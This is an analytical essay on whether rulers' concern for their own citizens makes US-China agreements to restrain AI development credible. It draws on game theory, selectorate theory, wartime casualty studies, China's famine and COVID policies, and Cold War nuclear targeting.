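# Whether rival governments' concern for their own people makes cooperation on an AI arms race credible

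## The argument that rival rulers also want their people to live

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and some researchers, executives and diplomats want the two governments to agree on limits. They worry largely about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all domains that matter. They fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and nobody can correct them. An agreement would bind both sides to restraint, meaning they would pause or slow development of the most capable AI. The alternative is racing, or developing AI as fast as possible and accepting a higher risk of catastrophe.

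Any such agreement meets an old objection, which is that the other side will cheat. A common reply is that the rival's rulers have a population of their own and do not want it dead, so when they offer to hold back they probably mean it. The assumption that a rival state's rulers value the survival of their own population is the presumption of concern. It may well be true. It is also only the opening premise of a longer argument, which has five claims when written out in full:

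1. Rival rulers value their people's survival.
2. Uncontrolled AI threatens that survival.
3. The rulers believe that it does.
4. They therefore prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.
5. Other governments can therefore believe their offers.

Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true. A ruler might care more about his regime than about his people. If he does care about his people, he may still have nothing to fear, because engineers may find a way to control superintelligence. Or the danger may be real, but he may not see it. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argued that Chinese policymakers worry less about AI as a threat to humanity than about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and social unrest. A ruler who does see the danger may still prefer to race, because he expects to win or because a freeze would leave him permanently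 behind. And even a ruler who wants mutual restraint may gain by cheating on it.

Someone who gives each of the five claims a four-in-five chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). These numbers are invented, but they show how a person can be fairly sure that the other side's leaders love their country and still doubt that they would keep an agreement. Agreement is not hopeless if one of the claims is false, though, because a government that cares nothing for its people might still keep a treaty if inspectors would catch it cheating.

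### Kennedy and Sting

The argument is older than the AI debate. In his *American University Commencement Address* (June 1963), President John F. Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He reminded them that at least 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and that a total war would destroy within 24 hours everything both countries had built. He also said, "We all cherish our children's futures."

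Kennedy's argument relies little on the presumption of concern, although that sentence expresses only that presumption when read alone. He appealed to shared humanity to make Americans willing to negotiate, but relied on Soviet self-interest to explain why Moscow would comply. Just before that sentence, he had told his audience that even the most hostile nations will keep treaty obligations, "and only those treaty obligations, which are in their own interest." Later he granted that no treaty can give absolute security against deception. He wanted a ban on nuclear tests to be effectively enforced and to benefit its signatories enough. He also announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not.

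Sting's song "Russians" (1985) is the more sentimental and better-known version of the argument. Its hope of avoiding nuclear war rests on the condition "If the Russians love their children too", a line quoted in American Songwriter's *Lyric Of The Week*. Sting later explained that he got the idea from the care that had plainly gone into Soviet children's television programmes, which a friend at Columbia University picked up by satellite. That care is decent evidence about the people who made the programmes, but very weak evidence about the few men at the top of the Soviet state who controlled the decision to launch missiles. Kennedy had made the more careful claim that no government is so evil that its people lack virtue, which leaves open what the government itself is like.

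### Hinton's version

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has applied the argument to AI. MIT Sloan quoted him as saying, "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat." He was more specific in a December 2025 interview with the technology publisher Hejuan Zhao, transcribed in Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Speaking of AI taking over, he said that "none of the governments wants that" and that the United States and China would therefore cooperate to prevent it. He expected no cooperation on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, because he held that people cooperate where their interests align and compete where they conflict.

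Hinton in effect replaces the claim that rulers value their people's survival with the safer claim that they want to stay in power. A government that loses control to an AI loses its power whatever happens to the population, so even a tyrant who despises his subjects has a reason to prevent it. This strengthens the argument where it looks weakest, but rulers who want to keep power also have reasons to build powerful AI. Hinton told Zhao in the same conversation that a government in control of AI finds it very easy to suppress dissent, in the United States as much as in China, and that all the competitors want the smartest system. A ruler can easily have both a reason for restraint, the fear of losing power to a machine, and a reason against it, the fear of losing power to a rival.

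Hinton's proposal is limited to research and would not require any country to slow down. Research institutes in several countries, each with access to its own country's best AI, would test ways of making an AI not want to take over and share the results without revealing how the AI works. In July 2025, on the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he recalled that the Soviet Union and America had worked together to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War. His host Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, asked whether that pointed to a disarmament treaty. Hinton thought not. He said that AI has too many good uses for anyone to stop it, and that monitoring a rival would require access to all of its servers, which no country would grant. He doubted the treaty's feasibility rather than the value of a halt, and in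 October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely and with public support.

Hinton thinks China's government is more likely than the US government to act on their common interest. He told Zhao that he expected no collaboration from Washington while Donald Trump was in power, and that China's leaders were more likely to understand the threat because many of them trained as engineers. He seems to still hold this view. The Shanghai news site 观察者网 headlined its translation of a later Hinton interview with the remark that China understands AI far more deeply than the US government does (*中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多*, 2026). But his point about engineers is a guess based on the leaders' education, and Chan's reading of Chinese policy suggests otherwise.

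### The argument in 2026, and the case against it

Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, made the shared-survival argument in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* in August 2026. Greminger (2026) conceded that great powers want to exploit AI for their own advantage, but argued that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe and that this "shared instinct for self-preservation" may make cooperation possible. He pointed to earlier agreements between states with opposed world views, including those on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation, and asked only for common definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and a way to respond together.

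The difficulty is that a racing government does not want a catastrophe either, but accepts some chance of one in return for something it values. Greminger opens with a fair description of that prize, Trump's remark that whoever wins the AI race is probably going to win, "period".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for pursuing that prize in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, quotes its central line: "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability in every area. Aschenbrenner's claim could be true even if Xi Jinping cares about Chinese lives. It challenges the idea that restraint is better than a race. If losing means the end of freedom, accepting some risk of disaster may seem better.

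Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI, had two replies. The first was that the race may have no winner, because Aschenbrenner himself calls controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem and says failure could easily be catastrophic. The second was that a nuclear power that sees its rival about to gain a decisive military advantage may attack before that happens. These are good reasons to dislike a race, but not to expect the other side to stay out of one. Brakel conceded that cooperation "is foolish if China will race ahead regardless."

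### Two games

That concession can be stated precisely in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose each government must choose restraint or racing without knowing the other's choice. In the tables below, 4 is a government's best outcome and 1 is its worst. Each cell lists the United States' number first and China's second.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

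| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have received 3 if both had held back.

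A trust game, also called a stag hunt or an assurance game, differs only in that neither government wants to race alone.

| Trust game | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each government does best to do what it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can therefore both last, and which one comes about depends on what each side believes about the other. If the numbers are treated as amounts and *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. If holding back while the rival races would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven in eight. Two governments that both sincerely want restraint could then race because each sees slightly more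 than a one-in-eight chance that the other will.

The first four claims show at most that both rulers prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Both tables include that preference, so it doesn't show which game the rulers are playing. That depends on whether a ruler would want to race while the other side holds back. Concern for his own people might remove that temptation, if being the only one to race endangers them enough. Researchers have used formal models of AI races to work out when it does.

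A treaty's effect depends on which game the two countries are playing. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, neither country wants to regulate AI alone, for fear of handing the other an advantage. The article calls a treaty "a classic solution to such a coordination problem." That is right in a trust game, where a public signature can give each side the expectation it needs that the other will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, signing alone doesn't change the payoffs, so the countries also need a penalty for racing and a way to detect it.

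### Credible offers and broken promises

A ruler's offer is credible if the other side has reason to believe, given his incentives, that he will keep it. This differs from sincerity, which depends on what he intends. Foreigners cannot observe his intentions, but they can try to work out what he would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma he gains by cheating, so his word alone gives them little reason to trust him, even if he means it. His word gives them more reason in a trust game, but even there a government that has already decided to race prefers a rival that holds back (3 against 2 in the table), so it would make the same friendly offer as an honest government.

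There is also a commitment problem, because a government can make a sincere promise that later stops being in its interest to keep. Both governments might agree to a pause and mean it, but a year later one of them might find a method that would put it far ahead within weeks. The payoffs would then be those in the first table, not the second. Kennedy's remark that nations keep the treaties that serve their interest therefore supports a pause only if the pause remains in both governments' interest for as long as it is meant to last.

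Doubts of this kind dominate the American debate. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, contrasted China with the Soviet Union, saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). His objection does not depend on whether Chinese leaders care about Chinese lives. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, went further and suggested that Beijing would be "perfectly happy" to watch Washington frighten America into slowing down.

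### The view from Beijing

Officials in Beijing also ask whether Washington's concern for its own people makes its cooperation credible. Kennedy recognized in 1963 that distrust ran in both directions. He had read a Soviet text on military strategy that accused American imperialists of preparing a preventive war. He called the claims baseless, but he also warned Americans against forming an equally distorted picture of the Soviets.

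There is similar suspicion in 2026. China's government has rejected calls to slow down because it sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance, according to Leia Wang, a Carnegie Endowment scholar whom CBS News interviewed for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The calls themselves give Chinese officials some grounds for suspicion. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that the world pace AI development and, in the same essay, that democracies keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". To a government that is behind, restraint on those terms could look much like accepting a gradual defeat.

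That September, shortly before the American and Chinese governments agreed to open talks on AI, a Chinese analyst testing the five claims on the United States would have had reason to doubt one of them, that the rulers believe in the danger. CBS News reported that Trump had just dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

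## Do rulers value their citizens' survival?

A ruler may want to stay alive, stay in power and keep his citizens alive, and these goals can conflict. Muammar Gaddafi fought on in Libya in 2011 when exile might have saved his life. Other rulers have held on to power through policies that killed large numbers of their own people.

AI catastrophes also differ in what a ruler would lose. A superintelligence outside human control might kill everyone. It might take over the government, or help a faction do so, while leaving most of the population alive. A smaller disaster, such as a pandemic that terrorists engineer with an AI's help, might kill tens of millions while the ruler survives in a guarded compound and stays in power.

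| Catastrophe | Ruler's life | Ruler's power | Citizens' lives | Would a selfish ruler want to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | Lost | Lost | Lost | Yes |
| Ends the regime | In danger | Lost | Mostly spared | Yes |
| Kills many, ruler survives | Safe | Kept | Many lost | Only if the deaths threaten his position |

Only the last row needs the presumption of concern. Self-interest covers the first two, as in Hinton's version of the argument.

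Self-interest may not give a ruler a strong reason to avoid human extinction. A purely selfish ruler would treat a 2% chance that everyone dies as a 2% chance that he dies, and many coup plotters have accepted a higher risk of death for a smaller prize. He also loses nothing from a disaster that comes after his death, and in 2026 Xi Jinping turned 73 and Donald Trump 80. A ruler who also valued his citizens' lives would have far more to lose, so concern for them still affects how hard he would try to avoid extinction, even if he would want to avoid it without that concern.

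### A ruler who cares only about office

Selectorate theory describes how a ruler with no concern for his people would treat them. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow laid out its core in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) and gave the full version in their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

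The theory describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest group of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine the size of the coalition. In a one-party state, the selectorate is the people whose party membership or rank gives them a chance to help choose or remove leaders, and the coalition is often a small group of powerful individuals.

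The leader has a fixed budget. She can spend it on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods such as bribes, monopolies and patronage, which go only to her coalition. She keeps whatever is left. A challenger then offers a rival package. To stay in power, the leader has to pay her coalition "just enough" that its members would not do better by defecting, as Smith's side put it in a talk recorded in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*.

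Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the choice with a leader who has $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in society. If she needs 10 supporters, she can instead give each of them $100, which they prefer. If she needs 100, she can give each only $10, so they prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to them. Leaders who depend on many people therefore provide more public goods, because bribing so many would cost too much.

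In selectorate theory's model, a leader who stays in office gets the value of holding it plus the money she hasn't spent, and a leader who loses office gets zero. Neither payoff includes her citizens' lives. The theory therefore cannot establish whether rulers care about their people, and it is not meant to. It is relevant to the argument about AI because it gives a reason why a ruler might protect people she does not care about.

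Safety from an AI disaster is a public good much like national defence, one of the theory's examples. Money spent on safety research, or revenue forgone by slowing down, is money the leader could have given to supporters. But the $1,000 example assumes that the public good is worth as much to a supporter as to anyone else. A coalition of 80 million voters has no private shelter from a disaster, while a small one might have its own bunkers, vaccines and food. Protection for the general public would then be worth little to the small coalition's members, and the leader would lose little by not providing it.

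The theory's second mechanism concerns loyalty. A supporter who helps a challenger to power can't be sure that the challenger will keep him on, even if the challenger promised to. In the model, his chance of a place in the new coalition is *W*/*S*. That is one in two where a leader needs half the electorate, but one in 10,000 where a leader needs 100 people out of a million eligible ones. At odds that low, a supporter would have to be very unhappy to take the gamble, so autocrats with a small coalition and a large selectorate can survive policy failures that would bring down an elected government.

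People outside the selectorate can still revolt. In a later extension, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders respond to this threat either by suppressing the public goods that help rebels organise, such as free assembly and free information, or by providing more public goods to appease the public. Their choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue.

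### The dispute over the evidence

The 2003 book supported the theory with many statistics. It claimed, for example, that people in countries with the largest coalitions live nearly 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) concluded that this figure was more than four times too large.

Clarke and Stone objected to how the book separated the effect of coalition size from that of democracy in general. The two are closely correlated (about 0.8), so it is hard to tell whether people live longer because the leader needs many supporters or because of something else about democracies. An ordinary regression attributes to each factor only what the other can't account for. The book instead replaced its measure of democracy with the part that coalition size did not predict, which attributed to coalition size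 everything the two had in common. They proved that this was equivalent to leaving democracy out of the analysis.

Adding democracy back into the regressions made 33 of the 70 published coefficients for coalition size lose statistical significance or change sign. In one of the worst cases, the original estimate linked larger coalitions to higher government spending, while the corrected estimate linked them to lower spending.

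The theory's inventors conceded the criticism of their method but still defended the theory. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ran new tests that controlled for the other elements of democracy without the disputed technique. Coalition size had the predicted effect, and a statistically significant one, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. It explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of the 31.

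If Clarke and Stone are right, democracy in some broader sense accounts for much of what the book credited to coalition size, but an elected government still has more reason than a dictatorship to look after the public. Their criticism would mainly weaken the comparison among dictatorships, which is the one needed to study China. Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson questioned in 2015 whether the selectorate and the winning coalition follow from formal rules in authoritarian states. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members and a Central Committee of around 200 full members, but we can't tell from either number how many people Xi must keep happy.

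China's history also does not fit the simplest reading of the theory. Life expectancy in China rose from roughly 40 years in 1949 to about 65 by the late 1970s, under a government that answered to very few people. Either the coalition wanted a healthy population for its own purposes, or some of its members cared about the people themselves, or both.

### Which autocrats answer to anyone

Jessica Weeks's *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) distinguishes among autocrats without measuring the size of their coalitions. Audience costs are the domestic penalties a leader faces for making a threat abroad and then backing down. Weeks argued that an autocrat faces them too if people at home can and will coordinate to punish him, and if they dislike his backing down. For these costs to influence a rival government, it must also be able to see that punishment is possible. Many scholars had previously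 assumed that democracies were better at generating audience costs because voters can remove a leader.

She tested this on militarised disputes between states and found that democracies signalled their resolve no better than most types of autocracy. Personalist regimes and certain monarchies were among the exceptions and did worse, because their leaders can keep the elite from coordinating against them. New democracies and unstable dictatorships also did worse, because outsiders could not tell whether anyone could remove the leader.

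An elite that can punish a leader for a humiliating retreat can presumably punish him for a disaster too. This is an inference from Weeks's finding, which concerns crises rather than deaths. It also fits China less well than it once did, because Xi had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018 and has filled the top of the party with his allies, which brings his government closer to the personalist type. Even where a leader is accountable to an elite, that would not necessarily favour restraint, since the generals and party secretaries who might remove him for an AI disaster might also remove him for letting the United States get ahead.

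### How many of their own people governments lose in war

Deaths in war are a direct measure of how many of its own people a government is willing to lose. Valentino, Huth and Croco (*Bear Any Burden?*, 2010) compiled a new dataset of deaths in wars between states from 1900 to 2005 and found that highly democratic states suffered significantly fewer military and civilian deaths. They attributed this to leaders' accountability to citizens, which works mainly through four policies: democracies bring greater military capabilities to their wars, join stronger coalitions, choose battlefield strategies that lose fewer of their own people, and tend to fight in places that do not border their territory.

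The fourth policy is partly due to geography, since a country with an ocean on either side can easily fight its wars elsewhere. None of the four policies would do much against a loss of control over AI, because no army could confine it to another continent.

Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011), in *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, counted only battlefield casualties, over a longer period (1815 to 2001), with one entry for each country in each war. In their simplest model, regime type had no statistically significant effect on casualties, but the method of recruitment did, and conscript armies suffered more casualties than volunteer ones. They favour the explanation that a state takes better care of soldiers it has to pay for at the market rate.

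Democracies under attack lost a great many men. The table shows the average casualties the model predicts for conscript armies, controlling for the war's length and the army's size, strategy and military spending.

| Conscript army of | Without extreme cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| a democracy that another state attacked | 156,000 | 215,000 |
| an autocracy that another state attacked | 37,000 | 299,000 |
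| a democracy that started the war | 17,000 | 67,000 |
| an autocracy that started the war | 32,000 | 179,000 |

The ranking of the first two rows deserves little weight because it depends on whether the largest death tolls are included, and the spread around every figure is larger than the figure itself. The gap between the first and third rows is more reliable. Democracies lose few people in wars they choose and very many in wars that threaten their existence. Horowitz and colleagues concluded that democratic societies will bear such losses when authoritarian states attack them, sometimes even when defeat is certain.

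France, a republic in which men elected the parliament, lost between 1.3 and 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War from a population of about 40 million. In November 1917, after most of those deaths and a wave of mutinies, the elected deputies gave a large majority to Georges Clemenceau, who promised to fight on until victory. French politicians certainly valued French lives, since many of them had sons at the front, but they valued the survival of an independent France more. An American president who loved his country and believed, as Aschenbrenner does, that liberty will die if China wins the AI race could reason in the same way.

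A government's accountability to its own citizens does little to protect foreign civilians. In *Restraint or Propellant*, Downes (2007) studied wars between 1900 and 2003 and found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 civilians. A government's concern for its own people would likewise give it little reason to prevent an AI disaster that fell mainly on the other side's population.

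### The Great Leap famine

Mao Zedong stayed in power in China through what was probably the deadliest famine in history. The Great Leap Forward, his campaign to collectivise farming and rapidly industrialise the country, caused the famine between 1958 and 1961. Most estimates of the dead lie between 15 and 45 million. Yang Jisheng, a former reporter for China's state news agency, estimated 36 million in *Tombstone*, and the historian Frank Dikötter estimated at least 45 million in *Mao's Great Famine*. Estimates vary so widely because the registration of deaths broke down and because each one depends on a guess about how many people would have died anyway.

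At first the leaders were misinformed. Local officials, afraid of looking unenthusiastic, reported harvests that did not exist, and Beijing used those reports to decide how much grain villages had to hand over. But the leaders continued the campaign after they learned that people were going hungry. In April 1959 Mao circulated a report that some 25 million people in 15 provinces had no food, and told provincial leaders to deal with it. In July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to him during a party meeting at Lushan. Mao treated the letter as a personal attack, removed Peng and began a purge of officials who had voiced similar doubts. That year the state took a larger share of a smaller harvest and exported about four million tonnes of grain. It did not seriously change course until late 1960, and most of the victims died after the Lushan meeting.

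The April report suggests that Mao had some concern about starvation. But when he had to choose at Lushan between correcting the policy and protecting his authority, he protected his authority.

Selectorate theory fits this case well. The dead were overwhelmingly villagers, who had no say in who ruled, while the state gave priority to feeding the cities. The few dozen men who could have removed Mao had just seen what happened to Peng, so each had reason to stay loyal unless he was sure the others would also act against Mao, which is Weeks's coordination condition. Mao remained party chairman until he died in 1976. A single case that was already well known is a weak test of a theory, but it is enough to refute the claim that no ruler would knowingly let millions of his own people die.

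### Zero-COVID and its end

The COVID-19 pandemic is a better guide to China's present leadership than the record of Mao, who died in 1976. From early 2020, the government spent almost three years trying to stop every outbreak with lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine, at great economic cost. By the beginning of December 2022, it had reported only about 5,200 deaths. The official count surely missed some, but the policy undoubtedly saved a very large number of lives. The Communist Party had told its citizens for two years that it valued life more than Western governments did, and it could cite these figures as support.

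The government also had a fair idea of what would happen if it stopped. In May 2022, Chinese and American researchers estimated in *Nature Medicine* that an unchecked Omicron wave would kill about 1.55 million people in China, and that vaccinating the elderly and stocking antiviral drugs could prevent most of those deaths.

On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, a city under long Covid restrictions, killed ten people. Many Chinese people blamed the lockdown for trapping the victims. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some demonstrators called for Xi Jinping to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of its controls, in winter and with only about 40% of people over 80 having received a booster. The authorities acknowledged that about 60,000 people died in hospitals over the next five weeks. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer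 Center in Seattle later estimated that there were 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months after the controls ended.

It is uncertain how much blame the protests deserve. Omicron was already escaping the controls, and local governments were running out of money to enforce them, so a large wave may have been coming anyway. But the government could have spent 2022 vaccinating the elderly instead of testing young people, and it could have waited until spring to lift the controls. China's leaders seem to have put real weight on their citizens' lives, but more on order. The episode also fits the extension by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, with the complication that the government suppressed and appeased the protesters at the same time. Police tracked them down while the government granted the freedom of movement they had asked for, which left people less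 protected from the virus.

The American record is no better. The United States had reported more than a million COVID deaths by the time China reopened, about one for every 300 people, against roughly one for every 750 in the Seattle estimate for China. The comparison is rough because the American figure counts reported deaths over almost three years, while the Chinese figure estimates excess deaths over two months. In early 2020 Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward privately that the virus was deadlier than flu, and in March he said of the danger, "I wanted to always play it down." He lost the election that November, though narrowly in the states that decided it. More than half of the deaths came under Joe Biden, who had vaccines from the start and had campaigned on handling the pandemic better. Voters can punish a president for mass death, but also for restrictions, prices and much else.

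### What each ruler may be presumed to want

A catastrophe that kills everyone would kill rulers too, so it's reasonable to presume that Xi and any American president would want to prevent it out of self-interest if they believed the threat was real, whether or not they are kind.

Xi presumably has a stronger reason than an American president to prevent an AI disaster that would end his regime. He has no fixed date for leaving office, and autocrats who fall often lose their freedom or their lives. An American president serves at most two elected terms and expects a comfortable retirement, so a threat to the government's control that is ten years away would fall to a successor. The worries Chan described among Chinese policymakers are consistent with this, since they mostly concern dangers to the regime.

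The third kind depends on the presumption of concern alone, which can give it only modest support. Both governments clearly prefer to keep their citizens alive, and elections probably make that preference more dependable in Washington, though by less than Americans like to think. Yet within the past decade, each government accepted deaths on the order of a million while its leaders pursued other goals. If racing were likely to cause an AI disaster of that size but could also bring dominance over the other country, neither government's record would justify confidence that it would hold back to protect its people.

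## How Cold War planners judged what their rivals valued

American nuclear planners had to judge what Soviet rulers valued before choosing targets. Deterrence works by threatening something a ruler can't bear to lose, so a threat to kill citizens is weak if the ruler doesn't mind losing them. The planners had little direct evidence, and their judgment changed between the 1960s and 1980. After the Cold War, former Soviet officials described what their leaders had feared.

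### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, based his policy on assured destruction, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a surprise attack on American forces. In a draft memorandum of late 1964, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he wrote that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter Moscow. But he thought it reasonable to assume that killing about a quarter of the population (55 million people) and destroying more than two-thirds of industry would end the Soviet Union as a national society. He wrote that this would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation".

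McNamara's phrase "any industrialized nation" reflects his assumption that Soviet leaders would find intolerable whatever the leaders of any other modern country would. He did not claim to know what Soviet leaders in particular valued. He also assumed that both governments aimed to deter an attack and, if that failed, to limit the damage to their own people and industry.

The standard later loosened. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith had both worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. Their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, summarised in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, called the standard a "judgment" that McNamara had reached and that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. The Systems Analysis Office also estimated what American retaliation would do, counting in one-megaton warheads, each with the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

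| | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard in the 1964 draft | about 25% | more than 67% |
| Later standard | 20–25% | 50% |
| Estimated effect of 100 warheads | 15% | 59% |
| Estimated effect of 200 warheads | 21% | 72% |

The second hundred warheads would have raised deaths by only 6 percentage points and industrial damage by 13, and further warheads would have added even less for their cost. The standard is close to the point where more warheads were no longer worth buying. The price of American weapons probably influenced it as much as any theory of what Soviet leaders could bear.

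McNamara's threshold of 55 million deaths was nearly three times the 20 million Soviet war dead Kennedy had mentioned at American University. Setting it so far above what the Soviet Union had already survived was consistent with a rule McNamara gave in his 1967 *Mutual Deterrence* speech, that the United States had to assume the worst plausible case about an enemy's intentions as well as its weapons.

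### Pipes and the Soviet dead

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, thought the assumption about Soviet values was wrong. He published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary* in July 1977 and repeated its thesis in a talk that October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Defense* (1977), he said most of the Carter administration wrongly believed that the prospect of mutual destruction would keep both sides from war.

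Richard Pipes served in 1976 on Team B, a panel of outside experts that the CIA's director asked to review the agency's view of Soviet strategy. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986*, Pipes (1986) accused the CIA of "mirror imaging", assuming that the Russians thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. McNamara's phrase about any industrialised nation is a clear example.

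Pipes argued partly from history. He said a country that had lost tens of millions of people to two world wars, a civil war, famine and purges must have a different idea of unacceptable damage from a country that had not. In a line quoted in a hostile New York Review of Books essay, he wrote that if the Soviet Union lost every city of a million people but its essential cadres survived, it "would emerge less hurt in terms of casualties than it was in 1945". Reason's *Soviet Realism* (1981) put the point more crudely. According to the article, the members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had all served under Stalin, when the regime accepted the killing of 20 million countrymen as "an administrative necessity".

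Pipes based the rest of his case on Soviet preparations for war. The Soviet Union was reinforcing its missile silos, building shelters for its leaders, planning to evacuate its cities and running the world's only working missile defence, around Moscow. Pipes argued that a government that expected mutual destruction would not spend so much on surviving a war. He did not claim that Soviet leaders wanted war, but added that Hitler hadn't wanted it either, since an aggressor always prefers to win without fighting.

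Pipes claimed that Soviet leaders' values would let them tolerate deaths on the scale of the Second World War. He also made a claim about their factual beliefs, that they thought shelters and evacuation could keep deaths down to that scale. If they did think so, they might have risked war even if they valued their citizens exactly as McNamara assumed, because 20 million deaths is far below his threshold.

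Critics mostly disputed the factual claim. The reviewer in the New York Review, who had seen bombed cities, thought Pipes had little idea of what happens to them. He also pointed out that even if a Soviet first strike destroyed every American land-based missile, American submarines and bombers could still destroy the Soviet Union. Soviet figures had publicly said much the same. General Talensky, quoted in Time's *Russia*, wrote that nuclear war would be "suicide for the aggressor himself", and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader from 1964 to 1982, called it "unwinnable" and "madness", according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. These statements were weak evidence at the time, because a government planning a first strike would have said the same things.

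The shelters may also have been a form of deterrence, an explanation that doesn't require either side to have been foolish. *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, an essay published by the CIA, suggested that the Soviets prepared to survive and win a war partly because such preparations might prevent one.

The claim that Soviet leaders cared little about their people was weaker than it looked. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, so Soviet losses, like France's in the First World War, are evidence of what a country will endure when its existence is at stake. They are weak evidence of what its rulers would sacrifice for a gain. Losing 20 million people may also have made the Soviets dread another war more. Stalin's killings are better evidence of indifference, but they strengthened his hold on power, whereas a nuclear war might have ended his successors'. Pipes counted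 the shelters for ordinary citizens as a sign of readiness for war, but they are hard to explain unless the leaders valued those citizens, at least as workers and soldiers.

### Presidential Directive 59

President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980, and newspapers reported its main contents within weeks, as History News Network's *Jimmy Carter's nuclear war plans* recounts. A directive Richard Nixon signed in 1974 had already given presidents some options short of an all-out attack, but it still stressed destroying the industry the Soviet Union would need to recover. PD-59 emphasized targeting military forces, the systems that command them and the industry that directly supports a war, according to a comparison of the two directives published by the Office of the Historian. Soviet leaders were also a priority target, according to the National Security Archive,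 a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents.

One of the two reasons Carter's officials made the change was that a threat of all-out retaliation is hard to believe. A president who answered a limited attack by destroying Soviet cities would invite the destruction of American ones, so Soviet leaders might doubt that he would do it. PD-59 therefore called for forces capable of "fighting successfully so that the adversary would not achieve his war aims", in a passage quoted by the blog Isegoria.

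Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, said publicly that the United States had to threaten what Soviet leaders valued most, which he believed was their political and military control, their armed forces and their capacity to keep fighting. Richard Pipes approved. He said in 1986 that threatening the civilian population was not enough and that the United States had to go after military and political targets.

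A threat to kill a rival's leaders loses its force once it is carried out, because dead leaders cannot surrender. Leaders who expect to die in the first hour also have no reason to hold back. Under one declassified targeting document on the National Security Archive's site, planners would hold strikes on the national leadership in reserve for a long period, so that the Soviets would still have a government and an economy to lose after the first attacks on their forces.

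PD-59 changed which loss the planners expected to deter the Kremlin, but it would have made little difference to ordinary people. Many of the new priority targets were in or near cities, Moscow above all, and attacks on them would have killed millions.

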